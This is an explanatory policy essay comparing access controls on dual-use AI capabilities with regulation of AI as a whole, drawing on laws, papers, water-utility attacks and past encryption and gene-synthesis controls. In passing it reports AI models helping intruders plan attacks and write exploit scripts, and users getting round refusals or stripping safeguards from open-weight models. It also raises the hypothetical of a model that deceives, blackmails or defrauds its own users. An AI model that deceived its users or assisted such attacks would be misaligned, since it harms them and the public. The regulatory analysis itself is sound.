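# Regulating access to dual-use AI capabilities compared with regulating AI as a general category

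## What each approach regulates

Dual-use capabilities are abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers fixing them and intruders exploiting them. A model with detailed knowledge of virology may speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. Governments worried about such capabilities can restrict who may use the few that seem most dangerous, or they can impose duties that cover AI as a whole.

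Access control is any rule or mechanism that determines who may use a capability, what proof they must provide and how their use is monitored. General AI regulation places legal duties on AI systems, models or developers as a class, regardless of the particular danger. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example, and California and New York have narrower laws for developers of the largest models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks, and take measures to reduce those risks. None of these duties specifies which customers may use which capabilities.

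Both approaches often work through a platform, a service through which people reach a model, such as the developer's own interface, a cloud provider or a site that hosts model files. A rule with "dual-use" in its wording may still regulate AI as a general category. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the term "dual-use foundation models" for the most advanced systems as a class. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that EU lawmakers call a similar group "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

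The choice of approach determines who has to comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that some five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems, the most capable of their day. A law aimed at those firms places no duties on anyone else. Texas House Bill 1709, a 2025 proposal, would have required impact assessments even from companies that only used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, advertising a job on social media might have counted as such a use.

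The choice of approach also determines which dangers are left uncovered. Access controls cover only listed capabilities, while a general law may catch a danger that nobody foresaw. However, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules on general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Restrictions also prevent some beneficial uses, and can stop more legitimate work than harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They consider restrictions on a capability worthwhile when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

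### From chips to harm

A capability passes through many hands before anyone does harm with it, and a different kind of rule fits each pair of hands.

Export controls can restrict access to the chips used to train advanced AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised processors, and very few firms can make them. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95% and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines that the leading foundries need. With so few suppliers, export controls are easy to apply, but they are also very blunt because they block a country from buying chips for medical research as well as for weapons research.

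Regulation at the training stage usually relies on a compute threshold. Legal duties apply when the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), exceeds a set amount. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high impact capabilities", and its developer then has extra duties. The threshold is a proxy for capability and does not mark the exact point where danger begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released, whereas they can know the amount of compute beforehand.

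Cloud companies can do some of the checking. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes purpose, before a company provides a service. Presidents Trump (in 2021) and Biden (in 2023) both moved to require such checks when foreign customers rent computing power from cloud companies. The Biden order lasted until January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits it with showing that reporting by cloud providers is administratively workable. No one has tested whether the reports would stay accurate when a customer is trying to hide.

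Training produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Rules at this stage can require the developer to guard the weights against theft, as nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison do, or govern whether the developer may publish them. Publication changes what later rules can achieve, because users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users could do this in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

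A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model as a hosted service can control each use. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish user restrictions from usage restrictions. Under user restrictions, the developer checks identities, compares customers with lists of known fraudsters or sanctioned entities, and closes the accounts of those who break the terms. Usage restrictions apply to requests, regardless of who makes them, and typically filter the model's inputs or outputs. These filters can be crude; in 2023, for example, the image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

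Ordinary law already applies to people who use AI models. Hacking is a crime whether or not the hacker used a model, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted offences under existing statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach holds the user responsible and doesn't restrict the developer. But it mostly works after the harm is done, and only if the police can find the offender.

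Finally, regulation can apply to the physical materials or to the target itself. A toxin design does little damage until someone makes the toxin, which is why the export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict chemicals and their precursors far more than information about them. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" for biological weapons that runs from a malicious intention to a biological idea, then to data such as a pathogen's genome, then to a live organism that someone has to culture, test and disperse. At each step they ask what currently stops people and whether AI removes that barrier. Limits on hazardous materials and laboratories probably still work when a model supplies the knowledge, but deleting dangerous methods from published papers may not. They add that AI might find a route to a weapon through materials that no one controls, in which case the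 physical barrier would fail too.

The closer a rule is to the chip, the fewer companies the government has to watch, but the less those companies know about what the technology is for. A regulator acting closer to the harm can tell good uses from bad ones much better, but has to examine far more people and transactions.

### What a rule can attach to

The thing to which a rule attaches is its regulatory target. Six come up repeatedly.

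| Target | What brings the rule into play | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone applies AI to a particular purpose | Texas HB 1709: impact assessments for companies using AI in hiring or lending |
| Model | A technical property of the model | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024: training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Company | A property of the developer | A trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch: over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
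| Capability | What the model can do in a test | Executive Order 14409: a classified cyber benchmark identifies "covered frontier models" |
| Platform | A company offers a service through which people reach models or computing power | KYC checks by cloud providers |
| Input | Someone buys or sells a necessary ingredient | Export controls on AI chips; screening of orders for hazardous biological materials |

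Access controls generally target a capability, a platform or an input, while general AI laws target a model, a company or a broad class of uses. The division is not strict, partly because what triggers a rule can differ from what the rule regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could cover companies based on the compute used to train a model, then regulate everything risky those companies do, including how they vet staff and protect research secrets.

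### Two kinds of small group

Worries about dangerous capabilities usually concern small groups of people, but there are two quite different groups to worry about.

One group consists of outsiders to whom AI gives an ability they lacked or could use only slowly. For example, in a campaign against Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026, unidentified intruders also got into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, drew on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and built tools, while OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, AI also helped with reconnaissance, attacks on passwords and movement within the compromised network.

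The other group consists of insiders, the staff or leaders of a company or government body who alone have access to the strongest systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one developer that keeps a powerful model in-house and uses it to make money on the financial markets, and another that quietly abolishes its internal oversight body. Rules about which customers may use a model would not cover either case.

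Measures against misuse by outsiders can make insiders more dangerous, and vice versa. LawAI observes that keeping offensive capabilities out of the wrong hands often requires centralising power. If only a developer and a few approved partners may use a capability, fewer outsiders can abuse it, but the insiders gain an advantage that nobody else can match or easily check. Publishing the weights reduces that advantage but lets more outsiders abuse the capability.

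### An example: flaws in a water utility's software

Suppose a user uploads a water utility's control software to a hosted model and asks the model to find security flaws in it. The software runs on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that switch pumps on and off and regulate pressure and treatment chemicals. The same request, word for word, could come from the utility's engineer, a consultant, the manufacturer or an intruder.

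An access rule would apply to the developer or to whichever platform offers the model. The developer would have to recognise the request as restricted, then establish who is asking and on whose authority, perhaps by requiring proof of employment or a letter from the utility. An approved user would get the full answer and the developer would keep a record; anyone else would get a refusal or a weaker model. Many developers would do this through a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. Honest engineers would face delay and paperwork. That burden could be serious for a small utility where, according to an executive quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, a single IT employee looks after everything from email to the controllers.

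A use rule, here the criminal law on hacking, would place no duties on the developer but would forbid the user to enter the utility's systems without permission. The user could still look for flaws in software they may lawfully examine, and would commit an offence only by breaking in. The police would then have to find the offender, which they apparently have not done in the Monterrey case.

A developer-wide rule would apply before this user opened an account. The developer would have to assess whether its model can find and exploit software flaws, publish a plan for handling that risk, and follow it. Many such laws also require the developer to protect the weights and report serious incidents, which New York requires within 72 hours. None of this obliges the developer to turn away this particular user, although a developer that took its assessment seriously might restrict access voluntarily.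 A day without water pressure in one county also falls far short of catastrophe as defined in American state bills on frontier models, which use thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Many of the attacks on water systems so far would have fallen outside all three rules. In July 2026 attackers struck utilities in at least a dozen US states, locking operators out of controllers that were connected directly to the internet, in most cases with no password set, according to an expert quoted in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. In Clayton County, Georgia, whose water authority serves 300,000 customers, pressure dropped and residents had to boil their water, though service returned within hours. In an earlier campaign attackers took over at least 75 controllers from one manufacturer through default or missing passwords, according to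 TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Attackers don't need a model that finds flaws to get into systems like these. Requiring utilities to set passwords, a rule at the last link in the chain, would do more to prevent such attacks than any rule about AI.

The AI rules still have a use. SC Media reports that on 19 August 2026 five federal agencies warned of attacks on another make of controller, in which the attackers use AI to write their exploitation scripts. Better passwords would help against those attacks too, but the warning suggests that AI can increase the number of capable attackers.

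### Mixed regimes and several kinds of evidence

Regimes rarely use only one approach. Executive Order 14409 selects models based on a capability, invites their developers to take part in a voluntary review, and relies on criminal law to address misuse. The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on cloud companies and auditors as well as developers.

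The evidence on how well these approaches work also varies in kind. Legal and economic arguments can show what a rule would cover on paper, but seldom how people will respond to it. Older controls on chemicals, banking or encryption have long records, but in settings that differ from AI. AI laws are new, and much of the information about developers' access programmes comes from the developers themselves.

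Tests of models give precise numbers about artificial situations. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, ran 16,980 tests on ten models, and that the three best commercial ones produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about nine out of ten attempts. But Frenos supplied information about the targets and used simulated environments, and the models sometimes assumed access they did not have. In the real attempt in Monterrey, the intruders failed to breach the operational controls.

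Incidents show what people do outside the laboratory, but only when someone notices and reports them. No federal rule requires local US water utilities to disclose a hack, so the count of a dozen states in July 2026 depends on which utilities chose to report one.

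## The arguments over what a rule should target

The current argument over regulatory targets took shape in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable AI models and enforce them before release. Jeremy Howard, who had reviewed a draft, answered in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate the use of models rather than their development. Other writers have argued for regulating access, companies or laboratory equipment, or for strengthening the likely targets of an attack. Most of them accept that AI could do serious harm. They disagree mainly about whether the authorities can reach the people who would misuse a model, and whether anyone will recognise a dangerous capability early enough to restrict it.

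### Controlling access at a few points

The case for access control starts from what a person needs to do harm. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. Most misuses require several ingredients. A propagandist running an influence campaign, for example, needs both generated text and accounts that look authentic.

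A hosted model's capabilities are convenient to restrict because the developer already handles every request. The government can deal with a handful of companies instead of millions of users, and customers who never ask for a restricted capability should notice little. A developer that stores the model's outputs can also help police with a warrant catch offenders by matching a suspicious text to an account, although Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that such a database raises privacy concerns, uses computing power and sometimes produces false matches.

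How well access control works depends on how much harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Few people have a good reason to ask for the most toxic molecules a model can design. Spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to each victim, is much harder to spot because the text resembles ordinary business correspondence. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which helps a company write to its staff and also helps a propagandist spread disinformation. The developer can't see the context that distinguishes the two uses. Access control therefore seems best suited to capabilities with few legitimate users, or with users who can easily prove who they are.

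The IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* proposes a separate tier for dual-use hazards, alongside rules for more ordinary uses. This scheme can leave most uses of AI free of identity checks, but someone has to decide which capabilities belong in the hazardous tier.

That decision is the weak point, because a developer can't restrict a capability that nobody has noticed. Anderljung and Hazell do not expect pre-release assessments to be comprehensive, since people will find uses for a model that its developer did not foresee. They also define misuse as intentional, which leaves out accidents and incompetence. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the model wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group. Access control would not prevent this, because the bank would pass any identity check and assessing loans is an ordinary use.

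### Regulating uses and leaving the tools alone

Howard, who helped devise an early method for training language models, thinks that restricting the model is a mistake. He argues that a model is only a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and that nothing happens in the world until someone connects it to a system that acts on them. He concludes that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model can't cause harm without being used.

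Howard's second premise is that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer could comply with a law that demands such a guarantee only by keeping the model private and letting the public use it through a narrow service. Howard believes this would give dangerous power to those who still have full access. He would rather punish harmful use, regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. Some of these connections would first need safety checks and audits.

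A year later, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) restated the distinction in terms that are easier to write into law. Releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, while deploying it means running it as part of a system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Howard would regulate only deployment, including deployment inside the company that trained the model.

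Howard illustrated the point with Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose developer had tuned it to follow Communist Party positions. Its response to a question about detention camps in Xinjiang described reports of them as a lie. Another developer then trained it further, for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the altered version's response included an estimate of one million detainees. Howard used the case to criticise a proposal from the sponsor of California's SB 1047, under which the original developer would escape liability only if someone else's changes took more than 25% of the original computation. Under that rule, Qwen's developer would have remained liable for the altered model, even though another developer had reversed its behaviour with very little training. Howard later added a correction to the essay, saying legislative staff had told him that the faults he found in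 the bill came from an error in a definition, and that the original definitions had targeted systems rather than models, as he recommended.

The venture capital firm a16z makes the same argument more bluntly by comparing AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but lawmakers don't create a separate regime for making hammers. The firm has a financial interest in this argument because it invests in AI start-ups that would have to comply with rules on model development. However, the worry about small developers does not depend on that interest. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), predicts that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools.

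Much existing law already applies to AI in this way. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine. The law still protects patients' data when a hospital adopts an AI tool, because the hospital has a duty to protect the data whatever technology it uses.

HIPAA works because the authorities can find a hospital, and the hospital has money and a reputation to lose. The same is true of the bank in the loan example, so rules on use are a good fit for discrimination. Rejected applicants can complain about a decision by a known company, regardless of how many operations went into training the model. Rules on use are less suited to anonymous intruders. Anderljung and colleagues note that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are generally harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries.

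Existing law can also stop working if AI removes something that used to limit the harm. A ban on biological weapons is easier to enforce when only a few trained specialists could break it. If a model gave many more people the missing expertise, the same penalties would have to deter all of them. Whether current models do this is an empirical question, and one to ask before deciding that old laws suffice. The hammer analogy depends on the answer being no, because hammers have not recently become much more powerful.

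Users may also be unable to see the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives people, to arise during training. A customer is unlikely to detect such a trait and may be its victim. A rule that places duties on the user makes little sense if the model blackmails or defrauds that user. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued similarly, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that some risks are inherent in the model. The witness said that nobody can list everything people will do with a system like ChatGPT, so regulators who address one use at a time cannot keep up.

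Howard is right that harm requires use, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If a thief copies a dangerous model, or its developer publishes it, it may be used when no one can intervene. His Qwen example also weakens his argument. If strangers can reverse a developer's choices so easily, it is unfair to hold the developer responsible for everything they do afterwards, but it is also more important to know what the model can do before releasing it. Howard answers that models will leak whatever governments do, and that most people will use them to build and protect things. That is a claim about whether defenders will keep up with attackers, which the nature of models does not settle.

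Use rules can also be more burdensome than their supporters expect. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, highlights another writer's warning that regulation by use or risk may sound friendlier to markets but often covers far more activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that under the Texas bill HB 1709, an employer who used a language model to draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment, and they found the same basic framework in proposals from at least a dozen states. They also expect such paperwork to push decisions about AI up to senior managers, whereas new general-purpose technologies usually spread through decentralised experiments. This is a strong objection to HB 1709 but a weaker one to Howard, who wants rules only for high-risk applications. However, a legislature that adopts his principle still has to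 define "high-risk", and the Texas drafters began from much the same idea.

### Testing models before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* was the first full statement of the case for intervening earlier. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would cover. The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes "could" because the proposed duties are meant to apply before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

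Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but specific skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also find abilities after release. For example, they discovered that a model often solves problems better if they ask it to reason step by step.

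Developers also can't reliably control a model once the public has it. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Finally, capabilities spread. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 trying to imitate ChatGPT, using LLaMA and sample answers from an OpenAI model.

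If all three claims are right, rules for hospitals or power stations will come too late for some dangers, because a capability nobody predicted may already have reached people no regulator can supervise. Under the proposed remedy, experts and governments would write safety standards, and some authority would enforce them, possibly by licensing. Developers would report on their work so that regulators could anticipate new developments. They would also assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it.

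One objection is that the tests may not work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying a system before release would mean predicting its behaviour with every tool and in every setting, including tools that don't yet exist. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, similar to how society supervises drivers and doctors. Wang and colleagues argue that tests are also less reliable for general-purpose models than for systems with one task. An evaluator testing a system that predicts loan defaults can identify the relevant cases and compare its predictions with what actually happened. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators measure broad abilities like reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Good answers may be weak evidence of how the model performs in actual work.

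The more unpredictable a model's capabilities are, the stronger the reason to test it before release, but the less a clean result proves. Anderljung and colleagues partly accept this. They call exhaustive testing nearly impossible, and they would have developers repeat their assessments after release when significant new information emerges. This brings their proposal close to the continuous evaluation in *Fortune*. The remaining dispute is whether an imperfect test is worth delaying a release. It probably is when a mistake would be irreversible, as when a developer is about to publish the weights, but the case is weaker for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw.

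Ball raised a separate problem, enforcement, in Hyperdimensional in early 2024. He argued that rules for frontier developers soon stop working because "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". The French company Mistral had just published a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on standard tests with about a quarter as many parameters. Some useful scientific models also needed only small budgets; one that designs genetic sequences had cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. Someone planning an attack wouldn't submit a model for approval, so a government that wanted to stop everyone would have to remove models, data and software tools from the internet, which Ball thought would require something like China's Great Firewall. His argument is strong against any plan to keep AI capabilities from everyone permanently, but weaker against the narrower aim of learning what the strongest new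 models can do while only a few companies have them.

### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed that the law cover large AI developers as companies. They agree with critics of model rules that training computation is an unreliable guide to danger, and with critics of use rules that the worst risks may begin long before a customer is involved. They argue that safety depends largely on what a company does around its models.

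Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with two models in the same building, a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge about biological threats and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, yet together they could be dangerous. Similarly, dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel may do what a single large one can, though none would attract attention individually. A regulator who looks at one model at a time could miss both cases, while one who supervises the company could ask which models it runs together and who has access to them.

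They compare this to the difference between medicines and banking. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. They see frontier AI as more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Company rules also avoid the awkward legal question of when an altered model counts as a new one. The developer could report any major new capabilities it has found at regular intervals, and big decisions in between, whatever it calls its products.

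Their strongest argument against a capability trigger is that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring legal duties. Governments currently rely on the companies for much of what they know about AI risks, so this could leave them unaware of dangerous capabilities. A spending trigger avoids this problem because a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, the figure in their sample statute, falls under the law whether or not it investigates its models. The company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be easy to notice.

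Rules that target companies have an important gap, as Ball and Ramakrishnan, who propose them, admit. Dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. A law for the largest developers would not cover the smaller firms that make such models, or the people who run them. Strict limits on possessing powerful models might then seem necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate what such a law would leave out.

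The proposal also says little about what a covered company must do. It mentions possibilities ranging from publishing information to the constant inspections and operating licences of the nuclear industry. The strictest requirements would revive much of the argument about testing before release. The case for targeting companies is persuasive, but it leaves open how much the resulting law would improve safety.

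### Resilience and physical chokepoints

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if dangerous capabilities are going to spread anyway, governments may do better to build resilience to them than to try to withhold them. In an earlier analysis, which Howard cites, they warned that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this "monoculture" could worsen security, partly because a flaw in a widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

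Resilience means making an attack less likely to succeed, whatever tools the attacker has. Anderljung and Hazell point out that in cybersecurity the same model can also serve the defence. Engineers can use it to find and repair flaws before an intruder exploits them. If they could ever make software free of flaws, intruders would have nothing to exploit. Restricting access may therefore also do harm, by keeping the model from defenders. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulation at the frontier, think that massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified if dangerous capabilities spread, and that defenders would probably need frontier models for that work.

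Anderljung and colleagues note that better tools for finding flaws help defenders only if they repair the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A large software company might manage that, but a water utility with one IT employee and controllers without passwords probably won't, even though quick repairs matter more there.

Access control can also support resilience by giving defenders time to prepare. Security researchers often keep a newly found flaw secret until the software's maker has issued a repair, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest treating dangerous capabilities of frontier models with similar caution. Even a temporary restriction could be worthwhile if it gives selected defenders a head start, but it does little good if they don't use the time.

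For biological weapons, physical barriers may be more useful than either. Ball's early essay in Hyperdimensional accepts that AI makes people worry more about such weapons, but argues for controlling almost every part of their production except the AI. Making a weapon takes specialised equipment, a laboratory, repeated experiments and practical skill as well as information. Written instructions don't provide that skill; Ball remarks that ChatGPT might explain how to cook an elaborate French hare dish without enabling him to cook it. Specialised machines have limited supply chains, so governments can monitor them without policing what people read or publish. He recommends export controls on machines that make DNA and RNA, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and customer checks at data centres and at cloud laboratories, where scientists run automated experiments remotely.

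In that essay, Ball relied on a RAND study from early 2024, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Models have improved greatly since, so the result is a poor guide to what they add today. His argument for physical controls doesn't depend on it, though, because the remaining physical obstacles become more important as AI supplies more knowledge.

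Automation is a more serious challenge. Ball himself notes that language models had already run experiments in cloud laboratories with little or no human help. If customers can order experiments they lack the skill to perform, one of the obstacles he relies on disappears, and the laboratory's own checks have to replace it. Howard considers a similar task, securing all the small machines that print DNA. He concedes that this would be "a big job", but says it would be less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

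Physical controls also do little to prevent cyberattacks, because an intruder needs a computer and an internet connection, which everyone else needs too. Controls on the chips that run large models are an exception, but they restrict legitimate uses along with harmful ones.

### Who bears the cost and what each rule misses

A rule is over-inclusive when it burdens people who pose no danger and under-inclusive when it misses harm it should prevent. All six approaches have both faults, but they differ in which harmless people they burden and which harms they miss.

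| Target of the rule or policy | Harmless activity it burdens | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to listed capabilities | Security and biology work by people who can't easily prove their credentials | Capabilities nobody has listed; accidents; discrimination by approved customers |
| Uses of AI | Everyday business tasks that a broad definition covers, such as drafting a job description | Attacks by people the police can't find; dangers that users can't detect |
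| Models before release | Research on, and publication of, models that turn out to be harmless | Capabilities that tests don't reveal or users add later; dangerous models built for one narrow task |
| Large developers | Low-risk work at companies that spend heavily on AI | Models from smaller firms; harmful decisions by customers, including discrimination |
| Resilience of likely victims | Little private activity, but utilities, software makers and taxpayers bear the cost | Attacks that come before the defences are ready; discrimination |
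| Physical inputs | Orders and purchases by legitimate laboratories | Cyberattacks, fraud and discrimination; weapons made from uncontrolled materials |

Discrimination appears in most rows of the last column because it needs neither a rare capability nor a malicious user. It usually happens when an ordinary organisation makes a bad decision, and the law can reach that organisation directly. Wang and colleagues explain why model rules suit this task badly. Systems that screen tenants, score borrowers or select job applicants raise similar questions of fairness, so one law can reasonably cover them all. A general-purpose model may also write children's stories, legal documents or code, and each use brings different risks. These uses mainly share technical features, such as the size of the model, and it is almost impossible to tell from a model's size whether a landlord treated an applicant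 fairly.

Access controls are weak against accidents in which everyone involved has permission to use the system. A supervisor of large developers could require precautions against a model that behaves dangerously during training or inside the company, where there are no outside customers to screen. Rules on use can address a hospital's reliance on a model it doesn't understand.

Unforeseen capabilities are the hardest to cover for any approach that begins with a list. Testing before release may reveal some of them, and regular reports from developers may reveal others before they spread. A government could then add an access rule for each one. Without testing and reporting, it has no dependable way to learn what should go on the list.

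The most difficult case combines several of these gaps. An unidentified attacker could use a modest open-weight model to break into a water utility. The developer is too small to be covered by rules that target companies, the model may have seemed harmless when it was released, no platform sees the attacker's requests, and the attack needs no special materials. Criminal law applies, but there is no identified suspect to prosecute. Only the utility's defences remain, so even a government that prefers to restrict access needs resilience.

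## How earlier controls on encryption, gene synthesis, banking and chips have worked

Governments tried to keep useful technologies and services from a minority of users long before anyone proposed doing so with AI. Four of those controls are similar enough to current AI proposals to compare. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and licenses exports of AI chips today. Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers request, and banks verify their customers' identities. The evidence is uneven. The encryption controls are over and their outcome is well known, researchers have tested gene synthesis screening by experiment, and the figures for money laundering and chip smuggling are estimates because people hide both activities.

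### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the number to try. Until late 1996 the US government classed encryption software as a munition, which companies could export only with a State Department licence. From 1992 they could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. American intelligence agencies could presumably search that many, and the policy was based on the assumption that few others could. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, therefore released a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

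People outside government soon broke encryption keys of the lengths that US export rules allowed. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found a 40-bit Netscape key in about eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days, just as the government was raising its export limit to 56 bits.

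Strong encryption was also easy to get. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and users soon copied it abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. The controls mainly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. A criminal who cared about secrecy could download PGP. Intelligence agencies also wanted to read ordinary traffic in bulk, though, and weak default settings probably helped them do that for several years.

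Those settings were still in use fifteen years after the government abandoned the rule. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites accepted a type of export-grade key. An attacker positioned between a user and such a site could make the connection use the weak key, even if both sides supported strong ones. This exposed Americans as well as users abroad.

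The controls also faced a First Amendment challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, regardless of any ideas the code expressed. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She later ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it lacked safeguards such as prompt review by a court. Two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew their opinion to rehear the case.

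That rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, and let programmers publish source code on the internet if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate ruling, although another appeals court had held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. It's hard to say how much the litigation contributed to the policy change. Software companies were losing foreign sales and had strong support in Congress, so the administration had reasons to give way even if it expected to win in court.

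The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models best, because people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. It is weaker for the most advanced models. One good programmer with a textbook could write strong encryption, but few organisations have the computing power to train a frontier model. A developer can also offer its model only as a hosted service, so users never receive a copy. The speech argument may not fully apply to AI either. Bernstein's case relied on cryptographers reading source code to understand each other's ideas, and nobody reads a model's billions of numerical parameters that way. A court might still protect the publication of those parameters, but it would have to extend the reasoning in these cases.

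### Gene synthesis

Laboratories usually order the DNA they need from companies, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes how these providers check the orders. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and sends close matches to a person for review. It compares the proteins that the DNA would produce as well as the DNA itself, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. The provider also considers whether the customer and institution are genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible. This is much like trusted access to an AI model, where most customers don't notice the checks and only the few who ask for something dangerous have to explain why they need it.

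Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested gene synthesis screening in 2023, with the FBI's approval, by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers. They disguised the orders using simple methods, and 36 providers shipped them. A provider that sees only part of what someone is buying may have little reason for suspicion. The providers broke no law, because the checks were voluntary. The failure had nothing to do with AI, since the virus's genome was already well known and an obvious candidate for any screening list. The test did not measure how many people could turn such fragments into a working virus, which takes considerable skill.

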